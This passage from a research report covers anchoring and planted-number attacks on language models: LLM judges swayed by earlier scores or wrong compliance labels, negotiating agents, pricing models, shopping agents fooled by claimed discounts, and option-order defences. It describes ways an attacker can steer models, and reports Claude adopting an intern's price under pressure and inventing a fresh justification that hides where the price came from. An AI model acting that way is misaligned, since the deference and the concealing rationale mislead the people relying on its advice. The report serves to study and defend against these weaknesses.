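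Some researchers calculate the index from logarithms, so that doubling a small number counts as much as doubling a large one. Jhang (2026) does this in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. With this method, the printing example gives ln(360 / 200) / ln(500 / 100), or 0.37 instead of 0.40. Figures from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

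Models differ widely on this measure. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an index of 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5 in a pricing scenario, where the other models gave the same answer whatever the anchor.

### How the probabilities move

A model's written answer shows only one of the numbers it might have given. *Anchors in the Machine* therefore averages all the whole percentages from 0% to 100%, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. It tests six open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, on questions such as the share of Asian countries in the United Nations. Replacing an anchor of 10 with one of 65 raised the average answer by 7.17 percentage points in the median model, which is 0.13 of the gap between the anchors. Higher anchors still mostly produced higher estimates with other pairs, from 15 and 70 up to 35 and 90.

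The shift is smaller than the 20 points in the human experiment, but that figure comes from one question, and all six models are small and old. The result mainly shows that an anchor can change the probabilities of many answers at once. A pipeline that records only the most probable answer could therefore miss an anchor's influence until a different answer becomes the most probable.

### Tracing the anchor through the model

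Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model through which a number in the prompt influences its answer. They turned 100 factual questions into multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options, including the correct answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. Before each question, they added a sentence saying that a slot machine had stopped on one of the two anchors. In the control prompt, they replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length.

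They then measured the correct answer's lead over the anchor in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The difference between two options' logits is the log-odds of one against the other, so it has the same unit as the bias *b* in the earlier formula. The table shows how much of this lead the correct answer lost, and how far the average estimate moved towards the anchor as a percentage of the options' range.

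| Model | Lead lost, low anchor | Lead lost, high anchor | Estimate moved, low anchor | Estimate moved, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.28 | 2.29 | 11.2% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.69 | 7.10 | 14.1% | 20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 0.31 | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.78 | 1.41 | 6.3% | 2.3% |

"Instruct" marks the versions trained to follow instructions. One question's options ran from 15 to 49 days. The largest shift in the table, 20.2% of the range, would add about a week to that estimate.

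To trace the effect, Owusu and colleagues treated the model as a network of components, such as attention heads, joined by connections. They ranked the components and connections by how much they estimated each contributed to the correct answer's lost lead. To test the rankings, they ran the control prompt but replaced the signals outside the top-ranked parts with those from the anchored prompt. If the correct answer keeps its lead, the few top-ranked parts must carry most of the anchor's effect.

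The best ranking of connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 means that even a tiny set of parts preserves the whole lead. No ranking of whole components scored above 0.71. The anchor's influence is therefore easier to locate in a set of connections than in a few biased components that a developer could switch off.

Within each model, high and low anchors acted through almost the same layers, mostly in the first half of the Llama models and in the middle and later parts of the Qwen models. After instruction training, roughly the same layers were involved, but different connections mattered most, so a repair made to specific connections might stop working after the model is updated.

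The slot machine's number was always one of the nine options, so the model might favour that option because it matches a number in the prompt, without changing its estimate of the quantity. The same applies to *Anchors in the Machine*, where 10% and 65% are both possible answers. An experimenter could test this by leaving the anchor out of the options and checking whether nearby values still become more likely.

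### Dice and prison sentences

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this check with an experiment on Jev, the commercial decision model mentioned earlier. The researchers gave Jev a shoplifting case and asked for a sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months. A single statement before the case gave the sum of two dice. They collected 500 responses for each sum from 2 to 12 and calculated the average sentence from Jev's probabilities.

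The model's average sentence was 6.25 months after a dice total of 3 and 6.55 months after a total of 9. Dividing the difference of 0.30 months, or about nine days, by the 6-point distance between the anchors gives an index of 0.05. Legal professionals threw the dice themselves in the human study that inspired the test, and the same two totals produced sentences of 5.28 and 7.81 months, an index of 0.42.

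A sum of 12 raised Jev's average further, to 6.81 months, although 12 was not on the scale. The effect therefore can't come entirely from Jev picking the option that matches the sum. However, the average fell slightly as the sum rose from 2 to 4. The experiment used only one case, so the 5,500 responses measure Jev's reaction to that case precisely but are weak evidence of how it would react to others.

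As with position bias, a shift this small changes the decision only in close cases. If software escalated every case with a recommended sentence above 6.5 months, the case would be escalated after a dice roll of 9 but not after a 3.

### Confident models are harder to move

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested whether one can predict which estimates an anchor will move. They gave six Llama and Qwen models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 50 factual questions with nine possible answers each. One question was how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died, and the sentence before it said that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or 79.

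Confidence here is the highest probability a model gave to any answer before seeing an anchor. The anchor's effect is the share of probability that moved from some answers to others, calculated with the same half-sum as positional bias among tools. An increase in confidence of one standard deviation was associated with about 3.7 percentage points less probability moved. Accuracy made no significant difference after controlling for confidence. A model that gives a high probability to the wrong answer that Gandhi died at 72 should therefore resist the anchor about as well as one that gives the same probability to the correct age, 78.

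Part of this result follows from how probabilities work. Suppose an anchor takes 1 off the log-odds of the model's preferred answer against a single alternative. An answer with a probability of 60% then falls to 36%, but one at 95% falls only to 87%. This is the near-tie effect again, except that the model is unsure about a fact rather than choosing between two similar products. An attacker can ask the question without an anchor, see how widely the answers vary, and plant numbers only where the model is unsure. An auditor can use the same test to find estimates that need protection.

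Confidence was a better guide in models that were trained further after their initial training on text. In the "base" versions, which had only the initial training, the relation almost disappeared when Owusu and Feldman pooled the two families, apparently because the same level of confidence meant different things in each.

High anchors also had more influence than low ones. In the instruction-trained models, the estimate moved towards a high anchor in 78% to 86% of cases, but towards a low one in only 50% to 64%, which is not far from chance. A seller who wants a high valuation might therefore steer the estimate more easily than a buyer who wants a low one. But this asymmetry may depend on the format, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct moved further towards the low anchor than the high one in the multiple-choice test above.

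### Bias or sensible use of evidence

All these experiments used numbers unrelated to the question, but in ordinary work a number in the prompt is often real evidence. Bose's results show how hard it can be to tell irrelevant numbers from evidence. On general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was exactly 0, whether or not it was told that the study was about anchoring. On questions about invented commodities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor.

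Bose accepts that a model with an index near 1 may be using the anchor rationally, even though the result looks like extreme gullibility. Nobody can know anything about an invented commodity, and the anchor was the only number in the prompt that looked relevant. A person asked whether an unfamiliar product costs more or less than $400 might also guess something near $400, assuming the question was not arbitrary.

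A standard formula for combining two uncertain estimates shows how strong this objection is. Let *u* be the typical error of the model's own estimate and *s* the typical error of the source that supplied the number. If the errors are independent and neither estimate is systematically too high or too low, the best combined estimate gives the number a weight of

*w* = *u*² / (*u*² + *s*²)

and the model's own estimate the rest. If the number rises by $1, the combined estimate rises by *w* dollars, so *w* is also the anchoring index of a perfectly rational estimator. The table gives its value for a source with a typical error of $100 and for a number drawn at random.

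| Typical error of the model's own estimate | Index, informative source | Index, random number |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| $100 | 0.50 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 0.99 | 0 |

If a number comes from an informative source, a rational estimator will barely adjust its estimate of a quantity it already knows and will rely almost entirely on the number for one it doesn't. This is Bose's pattern, so the index alone can't show that a model is biased.

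Bose proposes adding questions on which the model has partial knowledge, but has not yet run that test. It would show whether the index rises gradually, as in the middle column. The test alone might not settle the dispute, because Owusu and Feldman found that irrelevant numbers also have more influence when a model is unsure. A biased model and a rational one could therefore both respond more strongly the less they know.

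The experiment also has to vary where the number comes from. Jhang did this with 50 factual questions and anchors that were 1.5 times too high or too low. The prompt attributed the same number to an unrelated random-number generator in one condition and to a "reliable reference source" in the other. A rational model should ignore the random number however little information it has about the answer, but give the reference more weight the less information it has. The difference between the two indices shows how well a model distinguishes evidence from noise. AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones, and according to Jhang it does so across several pathways in the prompt.

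For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Jhang found an index of about 0.95 when the number was openly random, which is hard to explain as anything but bias. The index was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and also small for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The low value for gpt-oss-120b agrees with Bose's result of zero on known facts, and makes it more plausible that the model was using the anchor as evidence when it had no other information.

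These low figures are less reassuring when a company asks a model to value a used machine or a one-off consulting job, because the model can't have memorized the answer. A model that can recall an answer can give it without using any anchor, random or reliable. In a pilot, GPT-6.1 Sol and both tested settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash recalled so many of the answers that Jhang withdrew these models from the formal tests of anchoring.

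The dice experiment avoids this problem because the model has no correct shoplifting sentence to remember, and a dice roll is plainly not evidence of what the sentence should be. The experiment shows a real but small bias in Jev. *Value Leakage* (2026) gives a hint of how a strong general-purpose model behaves. It tested Claude Opus 4.8, set to reason at length, on estimates of uncertain quantities where a good outcome depended on the answer falling below a threshold. The model's estimates were usually much higher when the threshold was high than when it was low. The paper calls this strong anchoring, but the model may also have lowered its answers to get under the low threshold, or taken the threshold as a clue to the true value.

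Evidence on whether reasoning reduces anchoring is mixed. Takenami and colleagues found that reasoning models were less prone to anchoring in negotiations, and Jhang cites a similar finding from *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025). But *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that more reasoning did not reduce anchoring, though its test had only five anchoring questions.

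### Why a planted number works either way

The dispute matters less to someone who wants to steer a model than to someone judging its rationality. An attacker can steer a biased model with any number that gets into the prompt, even one that isn't about the product. To steer a rational model, the attacker has to make the number look like evidence, for example by presenting it as a reference price or an earlier valuation. The model would then give it the weight that such a figure normally deserves.

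Suppose the model's own estimate for a machine is $2,000, and the prompt contains a valuation of $3,000 from a source that seems equally reliable. The rational estimate is the average, $2,500. This assumes that the valuation would have been lower if the machine were worth less. If the seller chose $3,000 regardless of the machine's condition, the number is no evidence of its value, but averaging it in still raises the estimate by $500.

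In this example the index is 0.5, ten times Jev's index for the dice. A credible number can therefore shift a rational model's estimate more than an irrelevant number shifts a biased model's. The seller doesn't have to lie, because they can quote a real valuation of a better machine. A buyer who tests the model only with random numbers could measure an index of zero and still overpay.

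## Anchors planted as earlier scores, opening offers and list prices

Ordinary business records contain many numbers that look like evidence, such as the previous score on a resubmitted report, a seller's opening asking price, or the claimed former price on a product page.

### Low scores from an earlier round

Some pipelines have an LLM judge score a piece of work, send it back for revision if the score is too low, and then have the judge score the new version. The old score may still be in the prompt when the judge scores the revision. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether the old score affects the new one.

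The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of middling to good quality, covering summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight other models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. The baseline prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. A second prompt added that the text was a revision. A third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. The researchers made 100 calls for each combination of model, text and prompt at each of four randomness settings. Of these 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

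The text never changed, so its score should have stayed the same. The table shows how far the third prompt moved the results from the baseline.

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 points |
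| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 points |

Seven of the eight judges gave significantly lower scores, although for two of them the drop was tiny. The increases in acceptance for the two larger Llama models could be due to chance. Claude's interval is wide because the effect varied a lot between texts. Scores for code review fell by only 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of task.

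A small shift in score can change more decisions than a large one if many scores lie near the threshold. Gemma-2-9B's average score fell by less than a third as much as Llama-3.2-3B's, but its acceptance rate fell by nearly twice as much. Scores also fell for texts that had room to rise, so the upper limit of the scale was not the only reason for the drop. Among 60 combinations of judge and text with a baseline score between 3.0 and 4.5, the score fell in 50, and the average change was −0.23.

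Someone who can add a low score to a competitor's record could therefore make a judge more likely to reject the competitor's next submission. Even without an attacker, anyone who resubmits improved work may lose marks for the earlier failure. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test whether a planted high score would raise a grade. They used only scores below the threshold, because accepted work doesn't normally go through another round.

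### Whether the earlier score's value matters

Besides the earlier score, the third prompt contained an attempt number and a different block of metadata from the second, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the score. The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 one of the creative texts with earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. The text averaged 5.00 with the baseline prompt, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score.

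The probability that GPT-4.1's new score would start with a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero, while the probability of a 4 rose from 7% to almost 100%. These figures were practically the same for all four earlier scores, so on this text the presence of the metadata mattered far more than its value. This may be because the model treated any score below 4 as a record of rejection. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of the pattern, and the two larger Llama models showed little or no change.

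The result was different in a later test, when GPT-4.1 scored a summary. Each extra point on the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27. A straight line fitted to these results gives a new score of about 3.4 after an earlier score of 1.0 and 4.2 after 3.9, compared with 4.25 without any metadata. Extending the line to an earlier score of 5 gives about 4.5, which would mean a planted high score can raise a grade. However, the line was fitted to low scores, so it is weak evidence about high ones, particularly if the judge reacts differently to work that has already passed.

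### A wrong label in a compliance check

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 real cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns. People had labelled each case as compliant, "drifting" or prohibited, and an older classifier had agreed with them only about half the time. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to assess the cases again, with and without an earlier label in the prompt.

The old classifier had been wrong in 222 cases. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did, so showing the label nearly halved the number of corrections. Telling the model only that it was looking at a revision had no such effect. In the other 219 cases, the classifier had been right, and the researchers replaced its label with a wrong one. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the planted label in 17 (10.2%) of the 167 cases it had judged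 correctly without seeing a label.

This test comes closer to deliberate steering than the scoring experiment, because each planted label favoured a specific wrong answer. All 219 cases were drifting or prohibited, so a planted "compliant" label could have helped a bad message pass. The published results combine both possible wrong labels for each case, so they don't show how often that happened.

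### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

The researchers tried adding two instructions to the prompt. One told GPT-4.1 to assess each criterion separately before deciding, and the other told it to ignore earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. The table shows the scores for the summary mentioned above, then the share of correct compliance verdicts that changed to the planted label.

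| Addition to the prompt | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Change | Compliance verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 10.2% |
| Step-by-step assessment | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 13.4% |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | 4.3% |

The warning almost completely removed the influence of the earlier score's value, but the presence of the metadata still lowered the score. The warning also raised scores both with and without metadata. A company that tested it only on resubmitted work would see the average rise from 3.82 to 4.04, above the acceptance threshold, and might wrongly conclude that the bias was gone.

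The warning worked better on compliance. The planted labels no longer reduced GPT-4.1's average accuracy, although the margin of error was about five points either way. The warning only partly helped GPT-4.1 correct the old classifier's mistakes. With it, the model corrected 22.5% of them when it saw the old label and 29.7% when it didn't.

Step-by-step assessment helped GPT-4.1 find those mistakes, but the old label still influenced it. The correction rate rose to 36.9% without the label and 22.5% with it, so the label still prevented more than a third of the corrections. Where the old classifier had been right, reasoning lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.0%, even though no one had planted a wrong label. The scoring test covered one text and both tests used one model, so a company can't assume that either instruction will affect its own judge in the same way.

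### Opening offers between two agents

Agents have begun to haggle over real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents acting for the company's employees made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. An agent that accepts the first proposal, as many did in the simulated marketplace described earlier, pays the seller's opening price. If it bargains, the seller can still use that price as an anchor.

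Takenami and colleagues measured this with 161 items from online classified advertisements. The buyer and seller agents ran on the same model, and each had a target price. In one condition, they told the seller to open above its target, but not by how much. In another, they also told the buyer that the seller was using this tactic. Each condition included 322 negotiations.

The researchers measured the seller's success by its utility, which is 0 at an assumed lowest acceptable price and 1 at the seller's target:

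seller's utility = (agreed price − lowest acceptable price) / (seller's target − lowest acceptable price)

They placed the lowest acceptable price 30% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's, so a utility of *u* corresponds to a price 30% + 70% × *u* of the way between the two targets. The table uses this conversion to show where the average deal fell, with 0% for the buyer's target and 100% for the seller's.

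| Model | No tactic | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69% | 97% | 83% |

Suppose a buyer wants to pay $80 for a chair and the seller wants $100. With GPT-4 on both sides, the average price would rise from about $91 to $99 if the seller opened high, and warning the buyer about the tactic would lower it to $97. Across the four models, the warning undid between a sixth and a half of the increase. The reasoning models o1 and QwQ were less susceptible as buyers, but all six models are old.

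An opening offer could work without changing the buyer's view of what the item is worth. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) found that each new offer closely followed the average of the last two, as if the agents were splitting the difference. If both sides did this exactly, the price would settle at

final price = (first offer + 2 × second offer) / 3

A seller who opens at $100 and receives a counteroffer of $60 would get about $73. Opening at $130 would raise the price to about $83, even if the buyer still countered with $60. The final price rises by a third of any increase in the opening offer, purely because of how the agents make concessions.

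However, splitting the difference can't easily explain who benefits from going first. In the formula, the second offer counts twice as much as the first, which favours the side that replies. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) found the opposite in simulated negotiations over a camera, where the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer. A seller's opening price of $550 also generally led to a higher final price than one of $520. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes apparently the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The results suggest that an opening offer also pulls the counteroffer towards it, as anchoring predicts.

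Smaller models may also bargain against themselves. In one of the camera negotiations, a GPT-4o mini buyer offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and then agreed to $480. A seller facing such a buyer might gain more by waiting than by choosing a clever opening price.

### Suggested prices and who suggests them

A person inside a company can influence a price by suggesting one to the model that sets it. Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to set the launch price of a cotton T-shirt. The brief gave a unit cost of $12, a target margin and the price ranges of competing shirts. Without a suggestion, Claude's median price was $65 and GPT's was $58.

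The researchers then added one sentence saying that someone had suggested a different price. They varied the price from $10 to $1,000 and attributed it to one of seven sources, including an intern, a manager and the consulting firm McKinsey. They ran each combination 300 times, and the whole study produced more than 350,000 recommendations. The table gives the anchoring index for pairs of low and high suggestions, based on average prices across all the sources.

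| Low and high suggestion | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% below and above the model's own price | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| About 55% below and above | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| $10 and $160 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Implausible suggestions influenced both models less, so someone who wants a high price would do better to suggest a plausible one. GPT's average price was $57 without a suggestion and about $75 after a suggestion of $90, but only $70 after $160 and $63 after $1,000.

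The source of the suggestion affected Claude's prices more than GPT's. A suggestion of $78 raised Claude's average price by $8.46 if it came from McKinsey and by $5.17 if it came from an intern. When the prompt credited only "a previous analysis", the increase was $8.53, so an insider could have had the same effect as the McKinsey prompt without inventing an expert source. GPT's price moved by about $11 after a suggestion of $70, whichever source the prompt named.

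The weighting formula in the previous section could justify much of this behaviour, including Claude's stronger response to McKinsey, since a consultant's price may reflect information missing from the brief. GPT's equal treatment of McKinsey and an intern is harder to justify, although neither source gave any reason for its price.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tested vaguer briefs, replacing exact costs with ranges in one and removing the target margin and marketing cost in another, and the effects remained largely the same. This seems to conflict with the finding that uncertain models are easier to anchor, but the models may not have become much less certain, because the reduced brief still listed competitors' prices. The tests also used only suggestions within about 20% of the models' usual prices.

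The results cover one product and two small models. The researchers also tried Gemini 3 Flash, which showed little or no systematic reaction to the suggestions, but they excluded it from further tests because its answers were unreliable.

### The same suggestion after the model has answered

The timing of the suggestion had a much larger effect than its source. In another experiment, the model first recommended a price without seeing a suggestion. The researchers then asked whether it was sure and added the same sentence about someone else's price. They counted only conversations where the first answer differed from the suggestion, so every adoption in the last column means the model changed its answer.

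| Suggested price | Claude adopts it when it comes first | Claude adopts it after one challenge |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 3% | 84% |
| $52 to $78 | 15% to 43% | 97% to 100% |
| $100 | 0.1% | 64% |
| $160 | 0% | 13% |

After up to five challenges, Claude had adopted the price of $160 in 83% of conversations, compared with 13% for $10, which was below the cost of making the shirt. GPT also moved towards plausible suggestions after one challenge, but less often, and it resisted most implausible ones even after repeated challenges.

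This contrast is stronger evidence of poor judgement than the size of any single shift. The suggestion and its source were the same before and after Claude answered, so a rational adviser should have given the suggestion about the same weight both times. But the challenge also adds social pressure, and Claude may have taken it as a sign that the user wanted a different answer, so the experiment measures deference as well as anchoring.

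Claude also changed its reasons to fit the new price. In one conversation, it recommended $48 and described the shirt as a competitively priced premium basic. When told that an intern had suggested $160, it adopted that price and moved the same shirt into the luxury category. A manager who read only the final justification would find a coherent argument and no sign that the price came from an intern.

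This method requires sending the model another message after its first answer. A colleague at the keyboard or the other side in a negotiation can do that, but someone who can only put a number on a product page can't. A pipeline that makes a single call and acts on the answer is therefore not exposed. A pipeline that asks the model to review its decision might be exposed if the review prompt includes a number from an interested party, but the study did not test this.

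### Claimed discounts and real price cuts

A shop can place a reference price on its own product page by claiming a discount. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) tested this with lists of ten invented products. They asked models an open question, such as which coffee machine to consider, and let them recommend any number of products. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote one product's description to include a discount, 26% on average, while the price field stayed the same. It also paraphrased the other descriptions so that the target would not stand out by its style. The researchers shuffled the products and repeated each test 100 times.

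They also tested halving a product's price without mentioning the cut. The table compares this real cut with the claimed discounts on coffee machines. It shows the average change, in percentage points, in how often the models recommended a product. The brackets give the number of products whose recommendation rate changed significantly.

| Model | Claimed discount | Price actually halved |
|---|---|---|
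| Llama 8B | +9.5 (6) | 0.0 (5) |
| Llama 70B | +23.0 (9) | +11.3 (4) |
| Llama 405B | +19.0 (2) | +19.0 (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.7 (6) | +8.5 (2) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +37.4 (5) | +1.3 (3) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | +23.8 (6) | +11.8 (5) |
| Mistral Large 2 | +10.0 (2) | +5.0 (1) |

For every model, a claimed discount significantly affected more products than a real discount did, and its average effect was at least as large. But the averages overstate the typical benefit because they exclude products that did not change significantly. For Llama 405B, the 19-point gain from a claimed discount applied to only two of the ten machines.

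The agents responded weakly to real price cuts, which fits the earlier finding that they react less to price when products differ in many ways. The request also did not mention price. In preliminary trials where it set a limit such as "under $200", the models mostly sorted the products by price. A false discount is therefore probably most useful to a seller when the buyer has given the agent no clear priorities.

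The wording of the claim also mattered. When marketing experts added one sentence about a discount, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended each of the ten coffee machines significantly more often, by 44 points on average. With Mistral Large 2, the same approach did not significantly raise any machine's recommendation rate, and it moved two of them down the list. Filandrianos and colleagues also tested a prompt telling the models to focus on product features, but they reported its effect only for claims of popularity and exclusivity, and it did not reliably reduce the influence of either.

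Sabbah and Acar (2026), in *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article on AI shopping agents, found much less benefit from conventional promotions. They tested eight of them, including strike-through pricing (a higher price crossed out beside the current one), on four models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the agents as they influence people. Crossed-out prices had inconsistent or negative effects.

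These findings are compatible if the models in *Bias Beware* responded more to the language of a sale than to the size of an earlier price. An experimenter could test this by showing models the same product at $129 with no comment, with the words "on sale", with a crossed-out price of $149, and with a crossed-out price of $299. A difference between the results for the two crossed-out prices would indicate anchoring on the number. If "on sale" worked as well as either crossed-out price, the earlier price would be adding little to the effect of the sale language.

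### Fake deals

Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reported a test that also appeared on the blog No Hacks. Nine models made 6,156 Christmas shopping trips and bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of them. Claude Opus never bought it. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average. The headline figures show that many agents can fall for a fake offer, but they don't measure anchoring, because they don't separate the effect of a false reference price from that of anything else that made the deal attractive.

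F-Secure's *Cozy Sweater Cold Scam* describes a case in which an invented list price reached a shopper through an AI assistant. The writer, who works for the security company, saw a fraudulent shop's advertisement for a sweater and described it to ChatGPT, which found the shop and reported that the sweater was on sale for $59.99, down from $199, with only six left. ChatGPT also mentioned some negative reviews and recommended paying by credit card. A single case can't show how often this happens or whether the $199 made the sweater seem like better value. A person could read the caution and decide not to buy, but an agent with permission to pay might have completed the purchase before anyone saw it.

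## Shuffling the options and combining the answers

Someone can exploit position bias only if they know or control where an option will appear. A buyer can take that control away by shuffling the offers before the model reads them. The buyer can also ask the model several times with the offers in different orders and combine the answers, though this takes more compute.

### From one random order to every possible order

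The defence that needs the fewest calls is to shuffle the options once per decision and make a single call. With two options, the buyer can make two calls, one in each order. With a longer list, the buyer can use rotations, which move the top option to the bottom until every option has been in every place once. The list X, Y, Z becomes Y, Z, X and then Z, X, Y. The most thorough method is to try every possible order, or permutation. The table shows the number of calls each method needs.

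| Options | One random order | All rotations | All permutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 24 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 40,320 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

Putting the options in one random order stops an attacker from controlling their position, but it doesn't make each decision correct. Suppose offer X is better than offer Y by 0.5 in log-odds, and being listed first adds 1 to an offer's log-odds.

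| Method | Log-odds of choosing X | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|
| X listed first | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 82% |
| X listed second | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 38% |
| Average of the two probabilities | | 60% |
| Average of the two log-odds | 0.5 | 62% |
| Model without position bias | 0.5 | 62% |

A platform that wants to sell Y can get it 62% of sales by always listing it first. If the buyer shuffles the options, Y gets 40%, close to the 38% it would get from an unbiased model.

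Each purchase still depends on the shuffle. In a pipeline that always takes the more probable option, whichever offer comes first wins, so X gets only half the purchases despite being better. If the pipeline averages the probabilities from both orderings before it decides, X wins every time. A supplier who bids every week may not mind the single shuffle, because good and bad draws even out, but a job applicant who applies once has no later draws to offset a bad one.

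### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

With both orders, the software can calculate the merit gap *d* and the bias *b* separately. If *L*₁ is the log-odds of choosing X when X comes first and *L*₂ is the log-odds when it comes second, then:

*d* = (*L*₁ + *L*₂) / 2

*b* = (*L*₁ − *L*₂) / 2

One order gives only the sum of merit and bias, so no calculation can separate them. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proved this for a similar model. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proved that averaging probabilities instead of log-odds pulls the result towards 50% but never changes which option leads. The choice of average therefore matters mainly when software acts on the probability itself. If the threshold for automatic action were 60%, the example above would go to human review after averaging probabilities (59.8%) but not after averaging log-odds (62.2%).

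Both results assume that the bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. *BayesBench* (2026) instead assumes that it adds a fixed amount to the probabilities, which makes averaging them the exact correction. Real models fit neither assumption perfectly.

When the bias is very strong, using one random order stops the attacker from gaining by controlling the position, but it makes the buyer's choice almost random. With a merit gap of 1 and a bias of 5, the better offer wins 99.8% of the time from first place and 1.8% from second, an average of about 51%. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders would still give the correct 73%, provided the software can read the probabilities accurately. If it has only the model's choices, it must estimate the probabilities from very few second-place wins. In 400 calls with each order, the better offer would win from second place about seven times and the worse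 offer about once.

Biases of this size do occur. Zhang, Meng and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare summaries of news articles in both orders. Of the 908 verdicts affected by the order, 794 favoured whichever summary came second both times, and only one favoured whichever came first. Their estimate of the bias corresponds to a *b* of about 4.7 towards second place.

When the offers swap positions, the letters must stay in place. If X keeps the letter A in both positions, averaging cancels the position bias but leaves the label bias. With the label bias of 0.6 used earlier, X would still get 65% against an equally good offer after the buyer averaged the two orders.

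### Rotating longer lists

In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested rotations of the option list on eleven open models. The models sorted bank customers' messages into 20 categories and forum posts into 20 others. The researchers averaged the log-odds over all rotations, then repeated the process with the original list reversed.

| Task | Answers changed by reversal: one order | All rotations | Accuracy: one order | All rotations |
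|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank messages | 33% | 14% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| Forum posts | 33% | 18% | 60.9% | 66.8% |

Both measures improved for every model on both tasks. On a yes-or-no question about prompt injection, the share of changed answers fell from 18% to zero, but this follows from the method, because a list of two options and its reversal produce the same two prompts. Accuracy on that question did not reliably improve.

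Rotations leave some order effects because they hardly change which options are neighbours. If option Y comes right after option X, it does so in every rotation except the one that puts X last and Y first, so a strong offer may keep making the same neighbour look weak. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026) describes the same limit for questions about images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest sorting the options by their text before rotating them, so that the same set of options would always produce the same answer, whatever order the caller supplied. They did not measure the effect of sorting, and it might let a seller choose its neighbours by choosing its name.

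A buyer can make fewer model calls by stopping once one option is far enough ahead. With Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the average from 18 rotations to 10.6 on one task and from 20 to 9.0 on another. The researchers estimated with 95% confidence that stopping early would change at most 0.8% of decisions. With Qwen3-8B, they could not meet their limit of 1% of decisions changed on either task. These guarantees apply to ordinary lists, but an attacker who knows which rotations come first might arrange the list so that the option they are promoting does well in those and the software stops too soon.

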